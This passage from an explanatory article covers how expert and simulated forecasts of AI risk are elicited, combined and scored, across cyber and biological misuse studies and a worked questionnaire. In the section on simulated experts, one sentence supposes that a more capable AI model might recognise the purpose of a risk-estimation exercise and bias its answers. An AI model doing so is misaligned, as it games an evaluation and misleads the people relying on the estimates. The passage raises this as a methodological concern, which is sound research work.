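Other samples are much less representative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median risk of 70% among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They had chosen to attend, they answered after hearing the arguments, and the question was about the risk if nobody impeded AI development. The expert group in the 2022 tournament was also unusual. A reader of Morris's post pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only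 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement.

### Questions nobody can score

Humanity's survival to 2100 would provide little evidence about whose forecasts of extinction from AI were right, and nobody would be left to score them if extinction happened. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%, which imply survival probabilities of 99.62% and 97%. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally and then saw humanity survive to 2100 would give the superforecasters' view a probability of only 50.7%.

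*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such forecasts. The effects of wording are a good reason to distrust exact figures. But AI Impacts points out that every AI policy already depends on guesses about the future, stated or not. Its surveys also disproved the belief that nobody working in AI is worried about extinction, and that finding holds even if the 5% figure is inaccurate.

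Organisers have looked for substitutes that can be scored sooner. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe good short-term indicators of long-term risk as elusive. An indicator can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results. If worried and unworried forecasters both give some development a 30% chance of happening by 2030, the outcome will not favour either side. Morris reports that this was true of many short-term questions in the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI also found little difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI early and those who expected it late.

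Conditional trees are a way to find better indicators. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with them from 2022 to 2023. An expert names a development that would change their estimate of the long-term risk, then estimates how likely it is and what the risk would be with and without it. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%. A certain development has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and the expert would put the risk at 30% if it happened and 5% if it didn't. The numbers are consistent, since

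0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The average squared change in the estimate is one measure of how informative the development would be. Here it is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01. A development that was equally likely to raise the risk to 11% or lower it to 9% would score 0.0001, a hundredth as much. An organiser can therefore use trees to discard questions whose answers would barely change the estimate.

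The trees show what experts believe, and the organiser can later score their forecasts of whether each development happens, but not their estimates that the risk would be, say, 30% if it did. Experts may also fail to change their minds when a development happens. In METR's survey, 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters said what they would conclude from several hypothetical results. The survey has the same limitation, and its groups were very small.

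Another substitute is to have people predict what another group will forecast, which an organiser can check within weeks. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that such predictions are almost as good as actual outcomes for identifying skilled forecasters. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that one advantage is avoiding the error that luck adds to measures of skill based on outcomes.

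In the 2022 tournament, participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave much lower risks. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst fifths of each group on their median chance of extinction from any cause by 2100:

| Group | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

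*The Returns to Science* suggests that the people who best predicted others' estimates understood their opponents' arguments better, which would be a reason to trust their lower estimates. But the same pattern could arise without any difference in understanding, because people often assume that others think as they do. The median estimates in the tournament were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, so someone who believed 1% could predict others fairly well by assuming that they agreed, while someone who believed 32% would do badly.

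Understanding other people's views did not bring the two sides together either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's opinion about the long-term risks.

Accurately predicting a group's forecast is useful evidence of skill when the group is usually right. That is plausible for elections or exchange rates, where crowds have a track record. Crowds have no such record on extinction. A forecaster who correctly saw a danger that the others missed would score well only by also predicting that they would miss it.

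## Building a questionnaire for AI risk estimates

An organiser can make an AI risk easier to estimate by splitting it into parts that experts know something about. Nobody has much basis for guessing next year's total damage from AI-assisted crime, but a security specialist may know how often criminals who break into a small company's network manage to encrypt its files. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full procedure based on this idea.

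### Splitting a harm into steps

The procedure starts with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a method, such as a criminal gang that breaks into a small company's systems and demands a ransom. The yearly harm from such attacks is then

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself a product of several probabilities, because the gang has to complete every step, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and copying files. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming that the gang has completed the one before. Multiplying the four factors also assumes that they don't influence each other. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, since more gangs would probably try an attack if it became more likely to work.

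The researchers first estimate each factor for a world where AI gives criminals no real help, using incident reports and a specialist's review. They tested one reviewer by giving him 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, but this is weak evidence that review catches errors, because they had warned him that some values might be false, and two of his objections were only that the numbers seemed a little high.

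Experts then estimate how much AI would change each factor. Direct evidence is scarce, so the researchers describe a benchmark task and ask experts to imagine an AI system that reliably solves it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts estimate how likely a gang with full access to that system is to complete this step, and they repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and look up the matching estimates without questioning anyone again.

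This saves work, but it leaves the link between benchmarks and harm entirely to the experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 specialists, points out that a benchmark result mainly shows that a capability exists. It doesn't show how often criminals will use that capability or how much damage they will do.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried the procedure on ransomware attacks against small companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. There were ten factors with five benchmark tasks each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates and give a range and reasons for each one. The experts followed the IDEA procedure, with superforecasters leading the discussion. A study like this takes weeks or months,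 and this one covered only one of the nine scenarios the researchers wanted to model.

The researchers had no outcomes to compare the estimates with, so they checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average. The correlation between width and distance averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently made little allowance for the chance that their colleagues knew better. This checks consistency, not calibration, because an expert who confidently disagrees with the group may be the only one who is right. The researchers also found probable mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

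Splitting a risk into steps can make the overall estimate less accurate, because small errors in the same direction multiply. Suppose an attack has eight steps, each with a true success rate of 70%, and experts say 80% for each. The true chance of completing all eight is 0.7<sup>8</sup>, or about 6%, but multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%, which is almost three times as high.

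Ranges that are too narrow can also distort the total, even when the best guesses are right. For quantities with no natural upper limit, Murray and colleagues fit a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

If the most likely number of attacks is 10 and the curve runs from 1 to 100, the mean is 23.5. If an overprecise expert's curve runs only from 5 to 30, the mean falls to 12.5, although the most likely number is still 10. Risk estimates often depend on a small chance of very large losses, so overprecision tends to make them too low.

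### Simulated experts

Recruiting nine experts for each scenario would have been slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce estimates for all nine. They gave it five invented profiles, such as a specialist who tests companies' defences by attacking them, and averaged the answers. The published instructions for this method include a statement that the model has been overconfident in the past and an explanation of what a calibrated 20% means.

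In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the human experts' by less than 6% on average. The two groups differed much more on quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The simulated experts also made errors that the human experts mostly avoided. They sometimes estimated that criminals would gain less from a more capable AI system, although they had been told that it could do everything the weaker one could. In two of the nine scenarios, their estimates implied that AI available in 2025 reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those for a world without AI, which left less chance of very large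 losses.

Agreement with human experts would not prove that the simulated estimates are accurate, because nobody knows whether the experts' estimates are accurate. In earlier tests, the simulated estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but not those of another. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the experts' estimates are themselves an uncertain standard of comparison.

Five profiles of one model are also not five independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent opinions would (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.9)). Jackson and colleagues add a concern about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being estimated. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and bias its answers.

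These objections don't rule out simulated experts. The best AI systems now rival superforecasters on questions about world events, and few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. But Jackson and colleagues note that the benchmarks comparing human and AI forecasters don't yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. For now, an organiser can use simulated answers to find unclear questions before human experts see them, and should report any simulated estimates separately.

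### Asking 272 experts about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) had a much broader scope and used simpler questions. The three-round Delphi study ran from September to November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries. For each risk in their areas of expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario and for one in which companies and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

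Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing it under business as usual. The mean probabilities for four of the risks that they considered most severe were:

| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
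| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. As in the AI Impacts survey, participants with no idea may have put 20 points on each of the five levels, and the highest figures in the table are close to 20%. We can't tell from the averages how many participants did this.

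The definition of catastrophe may also have raised the estimates. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A participant who added up ordinary AI-assisted crime over five years could therefore reach the $100 billion threshold without expecting any single disaster. The scale also had a gap, because the level below catastrophic ended at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fit neither level.

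Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would cause a catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it from the separate answers. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. But many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone design a weapon could count under both of the first two risks in the table. If every possible catastrophe counted under the most likely risk, the combined chance would be 21.5%.

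The experts estimated less harm with precautions for all 24 risks. This is unsurprising, because the same experts answered for both scenarios and could see which one was supposed to be safer. The researchers kept the description of the precautions brief to avoid anchoring the experts on particular numbers, so the experts may have imagined very different policies.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, which is good for a long survey. Getting people to start was harder, as only 20% of the 826 experts invited from the researchers' database or on other participants' recommendation completed the survey. Others nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they may be more worried about AI than experts in general. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of answers per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

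### Biological risk and a trial with novices

Forecasts of biological risk show what an organiser can learn by including questions whose answers will soon be known. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

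An annual chance of 0.3% is about 1.5% over five years, far below the 21% that the Delphi participants gave for weapons and cyberattacks. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the Delphi category was much broader and also counted financial losses.

The two answers about epidemics can be checked against each other like the numbers in a conditional tree. If the risk is 1.5% with the AI capability and 0.3% overall, the capability can have at most a 20% chance, because a 20% chance would already account for the whole overall risk (0.2 × 1.5% = 0.3%). The check is rough because both figures are group medians.

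Most participants expected the capability to arrive after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' figures implied a risk of about 1.5%, five times their headline estimate. Their forecast about the test was wrong, but nobody can yet score their belief that the capability would raise the risk fivefold.

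A laboratory trial soon gave more direct evidence of how much AI helps beginners, which was one part of that belief. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that together model part of the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

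Before the results were known, 77 forecasters predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median forecasts:

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

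The forecast for the internet-only group was not clearly wrong. If the long-run success rate had been 12%, five or fewer of 76 people would have succeeded about 9% of the time. But if the rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million, so the forecasters did overestimate how much these models would help.

Superforecasters predicted the trial's result more accurately than the 30 biosecurity experts on the panel, who did better than the virologists. Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this order, because the groups were small and everyone predicted the same trial.

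The trial is weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people succeeded that the researchers calculated the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results across all tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable.

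Biology forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI enabled people with limited training to match or outperform experts on computer-based tasks. An organiser who tested forecasters only on benchmarks would conclude that they underestimate AI, but might conclude the opposite from laboratory trials alone.

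When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters also gave a median estimate of 0.7% for a hypothetical case in which the trial was repeated in 2026 and 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

That answer is hard to reconcile with their original one. They had first put the risk at 0.3% while expecting 27% of people with AI to succeed, slightly more than in the imaginary trial. The lower success rate without AI might explain part of the difference, since it makes AI look more important. But describing a worrying result may also have made an outbreak seem more likely. An organiser who asks what people would believe after a given result should therefore also ask what result they expect.

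### A worked questionnaire

Suppose a government office wants to know how much harm AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological incidents could do in 2028, and 12 people have agreed to spend about three hours each on the questions. The office could proceed as follows:

| Step | In this example | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Define the population | Every result that a list of named sources is due to publish from January to June 2027 | Evidence that scores depend on the reference class; judgment about which sources to list |
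| Draw questions within strata | A random draw of 40 benchmark scores, 30 results from trials of people using AI and 30 counts of incidents | Evidence for random drawing; judgment about the strata and their sizes |
| Mix in seed questions | The 100 results serve as seed questions alongside eight target questions about 2028 | Evidence that people who do well on some seed questions do well on others; judgment that this extends to the targets |
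| Word each item | One event, one threshold, one deadline and one source that settles the answer | Strong evidence that wording changes answers; little evidence about which wording is most accurate |
| Collect private estimates | Everyone answers alone | Mostly judgment, to prevent dominant members from swaying the rest |
| Discuss and re-estimate | A meeting about the targets, then new private answers | Evidence that second estimates are better, but not that discussion is the reason |
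| Ask for the expected number correct | One question after the 100 seed questions | Evidence that the answer differs from mean confidence; judgment about which to believe |
| Combine | Equal weights, unless the seed questions clearly separate the experts | Evidence for averaging and for performance weights; judgment about when there are enough seed questions |

The strata, which are groups of similar questions, prevent one kind of evidence from dominating the test. Benchmark scores are easy to find, so a single random draw from all the sources might contain almost nothing else. The office should decide how to weight the strata before it sees any answers, and then calculate a score for each one.

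Each result becomes a claim that will be true or false. The office needs a threshold for each one, and choosing thresholds by hand would let it favour surprising questions. It can follow a fixed rule instead, such as picking at random between the last published value, the value if the current trend continues and the value if the trend doubles in speed. Trials with no earlier result need a different rule, such as a threshold drawn at random from a range that people outside the panel proposed. Three of the seed questions might be:

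- By 30 June 2027, a developer will have published a score above 60% on benchmark B.
- In trial T, more than 15% of the participants with AI help will complete every task.
- Agency C will report more than 400 ransomware attacks for the first three months of 2027.

A target question should have the same form: "During 2028, a single cyberattack in which the attackers used AI will cause more than $10 billion in damage, according to agency C." Unlike the Delphi definition, this question excludes the accumulated cost of ordinary crime. For very rare events, the office can ask how many times in 100,000 the event would happen, using the same total for every such question.

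The answers to the seed questions don't exist yet, so nobody can look them up. The 100 claims take 50 minutes at half a minute each. The office asks participants to write down their reasons only for the eight targets, which leaves time for a discussion. It also decides in advance what to do if a source never publishes a result, and waits until every deadline has passed to calculate scores.

The discussion should start with the targets on which people disagree most, and establish whether they have understood the question in the same way. To test whether discussion helps, the office can pick 20 seed questions at random, have the group discuss ten of them, and ask everyone to answer all 20 again. If the answers to the discussed questions improve more than the others, thinking again can't be the whole explanation. One panel would give only weak evidence, but an office that ran this test every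 year would gradually learn whether its discussions help.

After the seed questions, participants estimate how many of the 100 they got right, counting any probability below 50% as an answer of "false". Suppose one participant's confidence averages 76%, but she expects 65 correct answers and gets 68. Her score is +8 (76 minus 68), while her estimate of the total is three too low. The German students who compared cities showed a similar gap between the two estimates, but which one was more accurate depended on how the researchers had chosen the questions. The office should therefore record both and wait for the results before relying on either.

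### How much 100 answers can show

Chance limits how precisely the seed questions can measure any one person's calibration. If someone gives *n* independent answers, each with probability *p* of being right, the standard error of the hit rate (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 100 answers at 70%, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated person would usually get between 61 and 79 right.

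AI results are rarely independent, because a single new model can raise many benchmark scores at once. Suppose the questions fall into groups of *k*, and any two answers in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*. The formula becomes

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] ).

With five groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the extra factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the standard error rises to 7.8 points. The 100 answers then provide no more information than about 34 independent ones. Spreading the questions over more developments helps much more than adding questions about the same ones:

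| Questions | Groups | Standard error at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | All independent | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 20 groups of 5 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 5 groups of 20 | 7.8 points |
| 200 | 5 groups of 40 | 7.2 points |
| Any number | 5 equal groups | Never below 6.5 points |

The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the office would have to estimate the real value from earlier results.

Suppose a participant gives 100 answers at 70% and gets 60 right. If the answers are independent, the shortfall of 10 points is 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. With five groups of 20, the same shortfall is only 1.3 standard errors, and the office should not adjust the participant's other estimates. Scores for a single stratum are even less certain, since the standard error for 30 independent answers at 70% is 8.4 points.

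Seed questions at 70% are also of little use for checking estimates of rare events. Suppose an expert gives a 0.3% chance to each of 100 independent events that really have a 1.5% chance. The probability that none of them happens is 22%, compared with 74% if the expert were right. The office could therefore easily fail to notice that an expert's estimates are five times too low. With 1,000 such events, it would expect three to happen if the expert is right and 15 if not, but no panel will answer 1,000 questions about possible disasters. For the rarest targets, the office has to rely mainly on the experts' reasons and on how well their estimates fit together.

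### Combining the answers

With so few independent results, the office should usually start from equal weights. It should also report different kinds of expert separately, because the mix can change the average. Suppose eight security specialists give a target event an average chance of 6%, and four generalist forecasters give it 2%. The overall average is 4.7%. With four specialists and eight forecasters giving the same estimates, it would be 3.3%. The virologists and superforecasters who predicted the novice trial differed by much more than these two groups.

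If the office has split a target into steps, it can recalculate the total with each factor at the low and high ends of the experts' ranges. The factors that change the total a lot are the best subjects for another round of questions or a new trial, and any that hardly change it need no further work. Jackson and colleagues recommend this kind of check because small changes in uncertain estimates can greatly alter a model's results.

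Some decisions don't require an exact figure. Suppose the specialists think that one safeguard would cut the risk from 6% to 3% and another would cut it to 5%, while the forecasters think that the first would cut it from 2% to 1% and the second to 1.5%. The specialists' estimate of the current risk is three times the forecasters', but both groups consider the first safeguard more effective. If the safeguards cost the same, the office can choose the first without deciding which group is right.
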